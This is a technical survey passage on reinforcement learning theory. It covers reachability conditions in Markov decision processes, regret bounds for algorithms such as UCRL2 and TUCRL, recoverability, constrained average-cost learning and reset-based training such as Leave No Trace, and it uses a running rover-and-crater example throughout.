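If a process is weakly communicating, the best attainable average is the same from every state, because the agent can travel to wherever the best policy earns its reward and the delay does not affect a long-run average. Tsitsiklis (2007), in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs*, proves a near converse. If a process is not weakly communicating, the best average depends on the starting state for a range of possible rewards. It can still happen to be the same from every state, but one cannot tell without solving for the best averages.

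*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) uses multichain processes to model environments with irrecoverable actions. This class is broader than necessary, since it also includes the process with two work sites. Failure to be weakly communicating is a closer but still inexact sign of an irreversible choice. For example, the process for the delivery robot that works in either a town or a city, with no road between them, is not weakly communicating, even though none of the robot's actions loses anything.

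The unichain condition does help with a common kind of safety requirement, a limit on an average such as the share of time an agent spends in a risky place. Tsitsiklis notes that in a unichain process some stationary policy, possibly a randomized one, is optimal under such limits, whereas in other processes the agent may need a policy that changes over time.

Suppose the rover with two work sites starts at site A, earns 1 for each step it stays there and nothing otherwise, and may spend at most half its time at A in the long run. A stationary policy that keeps within the limit must leave A with some fixed probability at each step. The rover earns nothing on the steps when it leaves, so its average reward is below 0.5. If the rover instead alternates between the sites and makes each pair of stays longer than the last, it moves less and less often, and its average reward reaches 0.5.

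### Every policy or some policy

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) calls a decision process ergodic if the agent can reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) uses the word in the same way. Puterman calls such a process communicating.

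They require the agent to arrive with probability 1, while Puterman's definition requires only a positive probability. In a finite process this makes no difference. If the agent always takes an action that has some chance of moving it one step closer to its target along a shortest route, it arrives with probability 1, for the same reason that the rover was certain to end up in the crater.

Moldovan and Abbeel extend their definition to an agent that is unsure which process it is in and has a belief, a probability distribution over the possible processes. They call the belief ergodic if, for every pair of states, a single policy leads from one to the other with probability 1 under that belief. The same policy must therefore work in every process the agent considers possible. Choosing actions at random works if these processes are all finite and communicating, because it eventually reaches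 every state. A belief over finite processes is therefore ergodic exactly when the agent is certain that its process is communicating.

The strict and loose senses have nearly opposite consequences for safety. In a strictly ergodic process, the agent keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows, so a rover will keep falling into the crater however carefully it drives. In a communicating process, the rover can get out of the crater and may also be able to stay away from it. Boutilier and Puterman remark that an agent can almost always choose to avoid some states, so strict ergodicity seldom holds in planning problems.

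Calling an environment non-ergodic also means different things in the two senses. Moldovan and Abbeel argue that most physical systems are not ergodic, citing a robot helicopter that cannot recover on its own after a crash. This is a serious objection to learning methods that assume a communicating process. In the strict sense, however, even a helicopter that could never crash would be non-ergodic if it could choose to stay on the ground.

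Cohen and colleagues write that in an ergodic environment the agent can recover from every mistake. That is a fair description of a communicating process if recovery means getting back to an earlier state, however long the return takes and whatever harm the agent does meanwhile. It would be wrong for a unichain process, where the doomed rover never gets back to base. By the theorem of Baumann and colleagues, every policy with an aperiodic chain has asymptotically ergodic rewards in a unichain process. This result does not extend to communicating processes. In the one with two work sites, a rover that starts at a random site and stays there does not have asymptotically ergodic rewards if the sites give different rewards.

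### How to check the conditions

One can check whether a process is communicating by drawing an arrow from s to s′ whenever at least one action can lead from s to s′. The process is communicating exactly when the resulting graph is strongly connected, meaning that a path of arrows leads from every state to every other. Testing this takes two searches from any one state, one following the arrows forward and the other following them backward, and both must reach every state.

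For a process with n states, this takes on the order of n² steps. Boutilier and Puterman discuss an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a lab. Its process has 400 states, so the check would take roughly 160,000 steps. By grouping states that differ only in irrelevant details, they need fewer than 30 steps to show that the process is communicating, though they choose the order of the steps well.

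Weakly communicating processes are also easy to recognize. This requires checking whether an agent can stay out of a given set of states forever, and Feinberg and Yang (2008) give a simple procedure in *Polynomial Classification Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes*. The procedure deletes every action that could lead into the set, adds to the set every state with no actions left, and repeats until nothing changes. From any state still outside the set, the agent can avoid the set forever using only the remaining actions.

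In the crater example, driving fast and driving slowly can both lead into the crater, so the procedure removes both actions. Without "retreat", the plain has no actions left and joins the set. Base joins too, because driving out from it leads to the plain, so the agent cannot avoid the crater. With "retreat", the plain keeps one action and the procedure stops. A process is weakly communicating if exactly one class of states has no arrows leading out of it and the agent cannot avoid that class, which this procedure tests.

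Feinberg and Yang prove that the same procedure decides whether a process is unichain, provided the process has a state where some action is certain to keep the agent there. Such a process is unichain exactly when the agent cannot avoid that state from any other state. The rover's process is therefore unichain exactly when the crater is unavoidable.

In general, the unichain condition is much harder to check, and the arrows alone do not determine whether it holds. Feinberg and Yang compare two four-state processes with the same arrows, in which the agent can get from each state to any of the other three in one step. In the first, the agent chooses its next state exactly. It can move back and forth between states 1 and 2 or between states 3 and 4, depending on where it starts, so the process is multichain. In the second, the agent has less control because each action leads to one of two other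 states with equal probability. Every recurrent class then needs at least three states, and two such classes do not fit into four, so the process is unichain.

Testing every policy in turn is impractical, since two actions in each of 50 states give 2⁵⁰ policies, about a million billion. Tsitsiklis proves that checking the unichain condition is NP-hard, which means that a method that is fast in all cases, which nobody knows, would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to verify.

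The proof starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem. Given a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. Tsitsiklis turns any such list into a decision process with two hubs, a and b. Each variable has a "true" state and a "false" state, and from either one the agent chooses which hub to go to.

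From a, the process jumps at random to a variable or a clause, and from b it jumps at random to a variable. At a variable, the agent picks one of its two states, and its choice can depend on the hub it came from. At a clause, it picks one of the three states that would satisfy the clause. To keep a and b in separate recurrent classes, the agent has to send one state of each variable back to a and the other back to b. The states that lead to a then form an assignment, which has to satisfy every clause because the agent must also get back to a from each one. A policy with two recurrent classes therefore exists exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

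### What a learner can check

All these checks require a list of the states and the transitions possible under each action. Even designers can get the list of states wrong. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of Breakout, a video game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The player cannot get from a full wall to one with a hole in the middle, even though the second wall looks like a valid state. If the designer includes it, the process is no longer communicating, although the game is no more dangerous.

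A learner that does not know the transitions cannot run the checks in advance. It can confirm that a transition is possible by seeing it once, but no number of failed tries proves that a transition is impossible. After 1,000 tries in which the transition never occurs, a probability of up to about 0.003 per try is still consistent with the data at the usual 95 percent level, and any probability above zero is enough to make a state accessible. The learner can confirm that a process is communicating once the transitions it has seen connect every state to every other, but by then it has already been in every state. The rover would have to fall into the crater to learn from its own experience whether the crater has an exit, and if there is no exit, it would never know for certain.

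## What learning guarantees take from reachability

A learner cannot safely check whether it could undo every mistake, so theorists usually assume that it can always recover and then prove a limit on how much reward it can lose. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) proved a well-known limit of this kind in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. Their limit depends on how long recovery takes, which they measure by the diameter.

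### The diameter

Let T(s → s′, π) be the number of steps that policy π needs to get from state s to state s′ for the first time. The diameter of a decision process is

D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[T(s → s′, π)]

For each pair of states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average. The diameter D is the largest of these averages. It depends only on the transition probabilities, and in a finite process it is finite exactly when the process is communicating.

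Suppose the rover can wait at base or drive out, has one action on the plain, and climbs out of the crater to base with probability ε per step. The trip from base to the crater takes 18 steps on average, as before. The trip from the crater to the plain takes an average of 1/ε steps to reach base and one more to drive out. All other trips are shorter, so the diameter D is 1/ε + 1 whenever ε is below 1/17. It is 21 when ε = 0.05, 1,000,001 when ε is one in a million, and infinite when the crater has no exit.

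### How an optimistic learner works

The algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, UCRL2, starts with a list of the S states and A actions and the knowledge that rewards lie between 0 and 1. It does not know the transition probabilities, the average rewards or D. It works in episodes, each with four steps:

1. For each state s and action a, it counts its past tries N(s, a) and computes the average reward and the observed frequency of each next state.
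2. It puts a margin of error around each estimate, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N(s, a), up to logarithmic factors. Every decision process within these margins counts as plausible. The margins are wide enough to include the true process with high probability.
3. Among all plausible processes, it finds one whose best policy earns nearly the highest average reward, together with that policy.
4. It follows the policy until it has used some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together. Then it starts a new episode.

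This approach is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. When the learner acts on the favorable guess, it either gets the reward it expected or collects data that correct the guess.

UCRL2 assigns the maximum reward to any state it has never visited. A rover using UCRL2 that has not visited the crater will therefore rate it as highly as any place on the map and keep trying actions that might lead there. This is a reasonable way to learn if the rover can always come back.

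### Where the proof uses the way back

The true process is very probably among the plausible ones, so the average reward that the learner predicts is at least about as high as the true optimum. The learner's regret is therefore at most roughly the gap between the reward it predicted and the reward it received. Most of this gap arises when an action leads to a worse state than predicted, so the proof needs a limit on how much worse one state can be than another.

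Let u(s) be the most reward the learner can expect to collect in the next i steps from state s, according to its optimistic model. Jaksch and colleagues show that

max u(s) − min u(s) ≤ D

The values u(s′) and u(s″) of any two states differ by at most D. From s′, the learner can travel to s″ by the fastest route, which takes at most D steps on average, and then act as it would have done from s″. The reward is at most 1 per step, so the learner misses at most D in reward on average, and u(s′) is at least u(s″) − D. A wrong guess about where an action leads therefore loses the learner at most the reward it misses on the trip back. If there were no way back, the difference in value could keep growing with the number of steps left, and this limit would not exist.

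The rest of the proof adds up the errors. After N tries of an action in a given state, the margin on its transition probabilities is about √(S/N), up to logarithmic factors, so the next try adds at most about D√(S/N) to the regret. Over all N tries, this adds up to about 2D√(SN). The total over all SA state-action pairs is largest when the learner divides its T steps equally among them, and it is then proportional to DS√(AT). Each change of policy can add as much as D more, but the number of episodes, and so of policy changes, grows only with the logarithm of T.

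With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

34 · DS√(AT log(T/δ))

for every T above 1 and every starting state. This bound is sublinear.

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that no learner can avoid the dependence on D. If S and A are at least 10, D is large enough and T ≥ DSA, then for every algorithm there is a process on which its expected regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT).

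The proof of the lower bound uses many copies of a pair of states, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1. Nearly every action in the state with reward 0 leads to the better state with probability 4/D. One action in one copy has a slightly higher probability, and the learner has to find it. When D is large, moves to the better state are rare, so it takes many tries to tell this action from the others. The upper bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of about √(DS), and later algorithms have closed this gap up to logarithmic factors.

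### A slow exit

Regret cannot exceed T when rewards are at most 1, so the bound for UCRL2 carries no information until it falls below T. For the rover, with S = 3, A = 2 and δ = 0.05, this takes the following number of steps:

| Exit probability ε | D | steps until the bound is below T | time at one step per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21 | 200 million | 6 years |
| 0.001 | 1,001 | 630 billion | 20,000 years |
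| one in a million | 1,000,001 | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 29 billion years |

The process is communicating in all three rows, so the theorem applies, but in the last row it gives no useful guarantee within any realistic number of steps. The constant 34 is loose, and a real learner may do much better than the bound. Even so, the lower bound implies that on the hardest processes the number of steps needed for a given loss per step grows at least in proportion to D.

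If ε is one in a million, the best policy is to wait at base for a reward of 0.1 per step. A single fall then adds about 100,000 to the rover's regret. A rover that falls in has only about a 10 percent chance of getting out within 100,000 steps. For practical purposes the crater is a trap, even though the process is formally communicating.

### States the learner cannot reach

UCRL2 can also fail in a process with no dangerous states. Fruit and colleagues explain that if the designer's list includes a state the learner cannot reach, UCRL2 keeps assigning it the maximum reward and a small probability of being reached. The learner never visits the state, so it never corrects those values. In a simulated taxi problem with 500 listed states, 100 of them unreachable, UCRL2's regret grew in proportion to time.

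Their algorithm, TUCRL (truncated upper-confidence reinforcement learning), treats an action's transitions to unvisited states as impossible once it has tried the action more than √(t/SA) times by step t. For a process with three states and two actions, that is about 316 tries after 600,000 steps. Because this threshold rises with t, the algorithm occasionally reconsiders these transitions for actions it has not tried often since. Its regret is at most of order D_C√(Γ S_C AT), up to logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with T. Here S_C is the number of states the learner can reach, D_C is the diameter of that part of the process, and Γ is the largest number of possible next states there.

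Fruit and colleagues present TUCRL as a method for any finite decision process, but they assume that the learner can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. TUCRL can therefore handle a crater the rover could never fall into, but not one it could fall into and never leave.

Even under this assumption, unreachable states weaken the regret guarantees. In a communicating process, regret can eventually grow as slowly as log T. Jaksch and colleagues prove such a bound for UCRL2, and *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives an algorithm with the smallest possible constant in front of log T for every communicating process.

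Fruit and colleagues show with a two-state example that guaranteeing logarithmic regret can make learning take exponentially long when some states may be unreachable. In state x, one action gives a reward of 1/2 per step. Another leads with unknown probability ε to state y, where the learner can get a reward of 1 per step. If ε is 0, every try of the second action loses reward, so a learner with logarithmic regret can try it only about log T times in T steps. But if ε is small and positive, the learner needs about 1/ε tries to discover y, and log T reaches 1/ε only when T is exponentially large in 1/ε. So no algorithm can have logarithmic regret when ε is 0 and also learn in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε whenever ε is positive. Fruit and colleagues recommend giving up logarithmic regret.

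### Counting lost reward instead of lost time

The diameter counts every step of the trip back as a total loss, even if the learner earns well on the way. Dai replaces it with the maximum expected hitting cost,

κ = max over s, s′ of min over π of E[Σ (r_max − rₜ)]

where r_max is the largest possible reward and the sum runs over the steps before the learner first reaches s′ from s. Since no step can cost more than r_max, κ is at most r_max · D. Dai proves that the bound for UCRL2 still holds, for rewards between 0 and 1, with D replaced by κ or by 1, whichever is larger.

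This cost can be finite when D is infinite. Suppose the rover could enter a valley with no exit where every step earns the maximum reward of 1. It could never return to base, but it would lose no reward by staying, so its hitting cost from the valley to base would be 0. In general, κ can be finite in a non-communicating process only if the best attainable average reward is r_max.

The crater is different because it gives no reward. The rover misses 1/ε in reward while climbing out and another 0.9 during the step at base. So κ = 1/ε + 0.9, which is almost the same as D, and both are infinite if there is no exit. A designer can add bonuses for moving toward better states without changing any policy's average reward. Dai shows that if κ is finite and the best average is below r_max, such bonuses can at most halve κ, so κ stays large when the exit is slow.

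### Limits on long-run costs

The results so far treat danger only as lost reward. Safe reinforcement learning more often uses constrained decision processes, which add a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s and a limit C on the average cost. The aim is to maximize the average reward within this limit.

Both averages depend only on how the agent divides its time. Let q(s, a) be the long-run share of steps on which it is in state s and takes action a, known as the occupation measure. If a stationary policy π yields a chain with a single stationary distribution μ, then q(s, a) = μ(s) π(a | s). The problem becomes:

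- maximize Σ r(s, a) q(s, a)
- subject to Σ c(s, a) q(s, a) ≤ C
- and, for every state s, Σₐ q(s, a) = Σ q(s′, a′) p(s | s′, a′), where the right side sums over all s′ and a′
- with no q(s, a) negative and all of them summing to 1.

The third line is the condition for a stationary distribution, written for pairs of states and actions. The objective and constraints are linear in q, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. In every state that the agent keeps visiting, the policy is π(a | s) = q(s, a) / Σₐ q(s, a).

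Suppose the rover, with ε = 0.05 and the usual rewards, may spend at most 10 percent of its time in the crater. As before, it spends twice as much time in the crater as on the plain, so it can spend at most 5 percent on the plain. The other conditions give 4 percent for driving out from base and 81 percent for waiting there. The rover should therefore drive out with probability 0.04/0.85, or about 0.047, at each step at base, which earns it 0.135 per step. Although this meets the limit exactly, the rover still falls into the crater about once every 200 steps.

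This method relies on the unichain condition, which the rover's process satisfies. In a unichain process, every solution of the linear conditions is the occupation measure of some stationary policy. In the process with two work sites, the conditions also have a solution in which the rover spends half its time staying at each site and never travels, which no stationary policy can achieve.

The error can be much larger in processes that are not weakly communicating, because the conditions do not depend on the starting state. They would allow a rover that starts in a crater with no exit to spend all its time waiting at base.

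### A disaster paid for once

Suppose the crater has no exit and destroying the rover costs 1,000,000, charged once when it falls in. A rover that always drives out is certain to incur this cost. But its average cost after T steps is at most 1,000,000/T, which tends to 0, so it satisfies any limit C ≥ 0 on the long-run average. More generally, transient states contribute only finitely many rewards and so do not affect the long-run average, as *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) notes in a proof. The same holds for costs.

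If the rover can climb out with probability 0.05, it can fall in again and incur the same cost each time. In that case, a rover that always drives out falls in on 1/38 of its steps, so its average cost is about 26,300 per step. A constraint on average cost therefore captures the fall only when the rover can recover and try again.

The designer can avoid this by assigning a cost to every step the rover spends in the crater. If the rover always drives out, it ends up in the crater forever, so its average cost is the full cost per step. Whether the constraint protects the rover therefore depends on how the designer records the damage. A single fall would count directly toward a limit on the total cost or on the probability of ever falling in.

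Sublinear regret has the same weakness, since a single loss of any fixed size adds only a constant to the regret. But the size of the loss affects the finite-time bound of Jaksch and colleagues, which grows in proportion to the range of possible rewards. If one event has a reward of −1,000,000 while all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound becomes about a million times larger.

### What recent results still assume

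*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* extends constrained learning beyond unichain processes. It uses a standard technique that subtracts a penalty λ from the reward for each unit by which the agent exceeds the limit, then maximizes the result. The technique works if some λ makes the best penalized value equal to the best value under the constraint, a property called strong duality. The paper proves that strong duality holds in every finite weakly communicating process in which some stationary policy meets the limit. Some solutions to the linear conditions may not be occupation measures of any stationary policy, as with the two work sites, but these solutions lie only on the boundary and never at a corner, so leaving them out does not change the best attainable value.

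The resulting algorithm has regret and total constraint violation of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, in processes whose rewards, costs and transitions are linear in known features. The best previous bound for this setting was T^(3/4). The paper leaves open whether a practical algorithm can achieve √T here, as earlier work has done for ergodic processes with few states, and whether strong duality extends to multichain processes.

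Besides weak communication, the algorithm needs a policy that stays within the limit by a known margin and an optimal stationary policy whose averages do not depend on the starting state. It also needs as input how much the starting state can affect the optimal policy's total reward and cost. The paper gives a two-state example, much like the two work sites, that has no optimal stationary policy, so the guarantee does not cover it.

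The guarantee also allows the agent to exceed the limit while it learns. A total violation of order T^(2/3) can grow without bound, although the average violation per step tends to zero. The total sums the differences between cost and limit, so steps with low costs offset steps with high ones, which makes it a better measure for wear or energy use than for injuries.

Much other recent work keeps the stronger assumptions. For example, *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025) does so for policy gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) extends these methods to the general case. Its review of earlier work cites several performance guarantees for unichain processes, but only gradient formulas for weakly communicating and multichain ones.

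Yu and Heidt give algorithms that learn optimal policies in any finite multichain process. Their basic method divides the states into groups within which the agent can move freely, plus states that are transient under every policy. It simultaneously learns the best average reward attainable inside each group and whether the agent should stay in a group or leave for another, and combines the answers into one policy. With probability 1, every policy it produces after some finite time is optimal from every starting state.

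This guarantee covers the policy that the method eventually finds, not what happens to the agent during learning. The data may come from a simulator or from several agents, and Yu and Heidt point out that a single run may not visit all the relevant parts of a multichain process.

Their method also requires knowing from the start which transitions are possible, though not how probable they are. For the rover, this means knowing that the plain can lead to the crater and whether the crater has an exit. Yu and Heidt suggest that a learner could discover the possible transitions by exploring, but the rover could do this safely only in a simulator.

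## Recoverability of value, and resets

An agent can become unable to return to a state without losing anything it values. Dai gives the example of cream in coffee, which nobody can take out but many people want there. A dropped glass, by contrast, does lose value if the agent has only glue to repair it. For any such change, one can ask whether the agent can return to the earlier state, whether it can still earn as much reward as before, and whether someone else can fix the problem.

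| Event | agent can get back to the state | agent can earn as much as before | someone else can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| rover falls into a crater with an exit | yes | yes | not needed |
| cream goes into the coffee | no | yes | not needed |
| glass breaks | no | no | yes, with a new glass |
| helicopter crashes | no | no | yes, with repairs |

Whether a change loses value, and whether that value can be recovered, depends on the agent's abilities and rewards. Adding cream to coffee loses value if the coffee is for someone who drinks it black, while breaking a glass loses little if the robot has a cupboard full of them. A new glass restores what the owner could do with the old one, but it restores the earlier state only if the designer's state space treats the two glasses as the same.

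### The same prospects from every state

Let g\*(s) be the best long-run average reward attainable from state s. Dai calls a finite decision process recoverable if

max g\*(s) − min g\*(s) = 0

where the maximum and minimum are over all states. Every weakly communicating process is recoverable. So are some processes with no way back, such as the one with the valley that has no exit but always pays the maximum reward. The best average is the same from base as from the valley, and entering the valley is like adding the cream.

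If the crater has no exit and the rover can earn 0.1 per step by waiting at base, the best average reward per step is 0.1 from base, 0 from the crater and 0.0875 from the plain, because a rover on the plain gets back to base with probability 0.875. The process is not recoverable, because the best average depends on where the rover starts.

However, the process counts as recoverable if the rover has to drive out every time it is at base, because its long-run average is then 0 from every state. A process fails the definition only if a mistake can lower the long-run average, and this rover's average is already as low as it can be.

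The definition can also fail when the agent has made no mistake. For example, the delivery robot that works in either a town or a city has different prospects in the two places, although it cannot choose between them. Comparing each state only with the states the agent can reach from it would avoid this problem.

### How quickly the agent catches up

In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) study environments that may depend on the whole history of actions and observations. They call an environment recoverable if, after any possible history, some policy still attains the best upper average with probability 1. The upper average is the highest level that the running average of rewards keeps coming close to, even if it drops in between.

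Recovery in this sense can be too slow to be useful. Suppose an agent stands on an infinitely tall ladder where only the bottom rung gives a reward, 1 per step, and each move takes it one rung up or down. The agent can always recover, but after climbing for k steps it needs another k steps to get back, so it loses more reward on the return the longer it has explored.

Ryabko and Hutter therefore define a stronger condition, value stability. Let agent A act arbitrarily for k steps and then find out what the environment is. Let agent B act optimally from the start. Over the next n steps, A must be able to act so that

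Pr(B's reward − A's reward > d(k, ε) + nε) ≤ φ(n, ε)

for every earlier history and every ε > 0. Here d(k, ε)/k has to tend to 0 as k grows, and the sum of φ(n, ε) over all n has to be finite. B's reward in this formula is a fixed sequence of numbers whose average tends to the optimum. After k wasted steps, A may fall further behind only by an amount that is small compared with k. The ladder fails this test, but it would pass if the agent could jump from any rung to the bottom in one step.

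In a finite process that meets Dai's definition, the expected reward an agent misses while returning to the best average reward is at most a fixed number, however long it acted badly before.

Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy attains the best long-run average in every one of them. ("Countable" means that the environments can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.) For environments that are only recoverable, Ryabko and Hutter prove that a single policy attains the best upper average in each, but its running average can still drop far below the optimum repeatedly.

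They show with another example why d(k, ε) has to be small compared with k. Action a always gives a reward of 1. Action b gives nothing at first, but in some environments it gives 2 once the agent has taken it more times in a row than it has taken a in total. The reward of 2 is available only after the agent has taken a at least s times, and the agent doesn't know s. To be sure of finding the higher reward, it has to keep trying longer and longer runs of b. If b never gives a reward, the agent has received nothing on more than half of all its steps by the end of each run, so its average is below 1/2 when it could have been 1. An agent that eventually stops trying will miss the higher reward in some environments. No policy does well in all of them, even though the agent can recover from any k steps while losing at most k in reward.

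For environments that are not recoverable, Ryabko and Hutter prove, under similar conditions, the weaker result that the agent attains at least the best average reward still available after the worst possible history. If that history traps the agent in a state with zero reward, the guaranteed average is only zero.

### The recoverability assumption for discounted rewards

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, give a version for discounted rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward at step t has weight γₜ. The weights have a finite sum, and Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + … is the weight that remains from step t on. The value of a policy π in environment ν, after a history h of t − 1 steps, is

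V_ν^π(h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …, given h]

Let V\*_ν(h) be the highest value that any policy attains after h, and let π\* be an optimal policy for ν. The environment satisfies the recoverability assumption if

sup over π of | E^π\*[V\*_ν(h)] − E^π[V\*_ν(h)] | → 0 as t → ∞

The expectations are over the histories that π\* and π produce in ν during the first t − 1 steps. Both terms contain V\*, so both agents act optimally from step t on and differ only in what they did before it. The assumption requires that even the worst behavior before step t make almost no difference to the expected value from then on.

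Whether an environment meets this assumption depends on the discounting. Suppose a rover earns 1 per step at site A and nothing at site B, and can move between them in one step. If it has stayed at B until step t, moving to A takes one step without reward, which lowers its value by γₜ/Γₜ. With the usual weights γᵗ, this loss is 1 − γ at every t (0.1 for γ = 0.9), so the assumption fails even though the rover can always recover in one step. With the weights e^(−√t)/√t, the loss is about 1/(2√t), which is 0.05 at step 100 and 0.005 at step 10,000. The assumption holds because this loss falls toward zero.

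The difference is how far ahead the agent looks. The effective horizon Hₜ(ε) is the number of steps, counted from step t, that carry all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight. Leike and colleagues note that if this horizon grows without limit, every finite weakly communicating process satisfies the assumption, even if the agent only partly observes the process's state. With the weights γᵗ, the horizon is constant, so the agent would have to recover faster and faster over time.

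### From asymptotic optimality to sublinear regret

A policy is asymptotically optimal in mean if the expected difference between V\* and its own value tends to 0. This criterion compares the agent with the best it could still do from its present situation. If the agent is in a crater with no exit, all actions are equally bad, so every policy meets the criterion. Regret instead compares the agent with a benchmark policy that may have avoided the crater.

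Leike and colleagues prove that a policy has sublinear regret if it is asymptotically optimal in mean, the environment satisfies the recoverability assumption, and the discounting meets three conditions: every weight is positive, the weights decrease over time, and Hₜ(ε)/t tends to 0 for every ε > 0. Regret here is undiscounted, and regret over m steps is measured against the best policy for those m steps.

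To prove this, let dₖ be the benchmark's expected reward at step k minus the agent's. Under the recoverability assumption, the best value available to the agent approaches the best value available to the benchmark. By asymptotic optimality, the agent's actual value approaches the best available to it. From some step t₀ on, the discounted average of all later differences is therefore below ε. A lemma turns this into a bound on the plain sum:

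d₁ + … + dₘ ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) · Hₘ(ε)

The first term covers the early steps, and the second allows a loss of ε per step after that. We need the last term because the discounted average also includes rewards after step m, which can offset losses shortly before it. When we divide by m and let m grow, only ε remains, and we can choose ε as small as we like.

Without the conditions on discounting, a policy could be asymptotically optimal and still have high regret. It could incur its losses at steps with little or no weight or, if the horizon grew in proportion to t, spend a fixed share of its time exploring. The weights e^(−√t)/√t avoid the second problem because their horizon grows more slowly than t. For ε = 0.01, the horizon is about 940 steps at step 10,000 (9 percent of the time so far) and about 9,200 steps at step 1,000,000 (0.9 percent).

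Leike and colleagues apply the theorem to Thompson sampling. In their version, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. They prove that this is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment, with or without traps. Its regret is therefore sublinear wherever the recoverability assumption holds, though the proof gives no rate. (Asymptotic optimality also gives the agent no reason to stay out of traps, which is the subject of the next section.)

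Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment perfectly can have linear regret. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, the best discounted policy is to drive out, even though the rover then ends up in a crater with no exit and its regret keeps growing. The rover's regret comes from its discounting, which gives too little weight to the distant future.

Sublinear regret does not imply asymptotic optimality. If one action gives reward 1 and another gives reward 0, an agent that takes the bad action at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has regret that grows logarithmically. But with discount weights γᵗ, its value at each of those steps is at least 1 − γ below the optimum.

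### Resets as recovery from outside

Most reinforcement learning takes place in episodes. After each episode, something outside the agent puts it back in a starting state. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that training typically includes thousands or millions of such resets, usually one every 100 to 1,000 steps. For a robot, that is every few seconds or minutes.

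They model occasional resets by replacing the transition probabilities p with

(1 − ε) · p(s′ | s, a) + ε · ρ(s′)

where ρ is the distribution of starting states and a reset comes every 1/ε steps on average. If ε is above zero, a finite process becomes unichain, because the agent keeps getting back to the starting states whatever it does. During training, then, no state is a trap. If the resets stop when the agent goes to work, the traps are back.

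Dai defines a reset-equipped process as one with an action, RESET, that always leads to the starting state and gives no reward. Dai scores a learner on its regret and on the number of resets it uses, since each reset may require a person's time. The benchmark policy cannot reset, because the trained agent will have to work without resets. This benchmark is fair only if resets do not raise the best average reward attainable from the starting state, so Dai assumes they do not.

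The rover violates this assumption. If it can reset from the crater in one step, driving out earns an average reward of 10.8/19, or about 0.57, per step, far more than the 0.1 for waiting. A rover trained this way would learn to drive out and fall into the crater every 19 steps. Without resets, the same policy would leave it there permanently.

Dai tested three learners on a simulated racetrack with four positions. At each position, one action moves the car forward with probability 0.8 and crashes it with probability 0.2, while two other actions always crash it. A crashed car stays where it is until the learner resets it to the first position. The car earns a reward each time it reaches the fourth position. The learners were UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm described earlier, a refined version of UCRL2, and Reset-UCRL, which is given the exact effect of RESET in advance and so doesn't need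 to experiment with it. In typical runs, Reset-UCRL earned more reward and reset less often than the others, and it never reset a car that had not crashed.

This track does not satisfy Dai's assumption either. Even the best action crashes the car with probability 0.2, so without resets every policy ends in a crash and has an average reward of 0. A driver who always takes the best action and resets after each crash earns a reward about every seven steps, but must reset on one step in six forever. The experiment shows that a learner can avoid wasting resets, but not that it can learn to drive without them.

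### Leave No Trace

An agent can also learn to do the resetting itself. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues train two policies in alternation: a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that brings the agent back to a starting state. The reset policy also acts as a safety check:

1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy's value function, Q_reset(s, a), estimates how well a reset would go after that action. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, this is the probability of getting back.
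3. If the estimate is below a threshold Q_min, the agent does not take the action, and the reset policy takes over.
4. If the reset policy fails N times in a row, the agent calls for a hard reset, which means that a person has to step in.

A threshold on the probability of return limits the risk of each action, but not the total risk over many actions. The rover has a 0.875 probability of getting back after driving out, so a threshold of 0.9 would keep it at base. A threshold of 0.8 would allow every trip, and the rover would be lost on its eighth trip on average.

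Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method in simulation. In a small grid with absorbing states, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78 percent without slowing learning. In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck, the method used half as many hard resets as episodic training and eventually reached the same reward. A cheetah that could run off a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets and earned a substantially higher reward, possibly because it spent less time at the bottom of the cliff.

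Allowing more attempts (N) before requesting a hard reset also reduced the number of hard resets. With N = 1, the puck task needed 64 percent fewer hard resets than with episodic training. With N = 4, the number fell by a further factor of 2.5, but the reward also dropped by less than 25 percent. An agent that is really stuck learns nothing during the extra attempts.

Resets matter even in tasks where no mistake is irreversible. In one task, an agent must swing a ball into a cup. An agent with only a forward policy caught the ball and then kept it in the cup, since that earned the maximum reward, so it never learned to catch a ball hanging below the cup. The agent with a reset policy repeatedly dropped the ball and caught it again, and learned the task.

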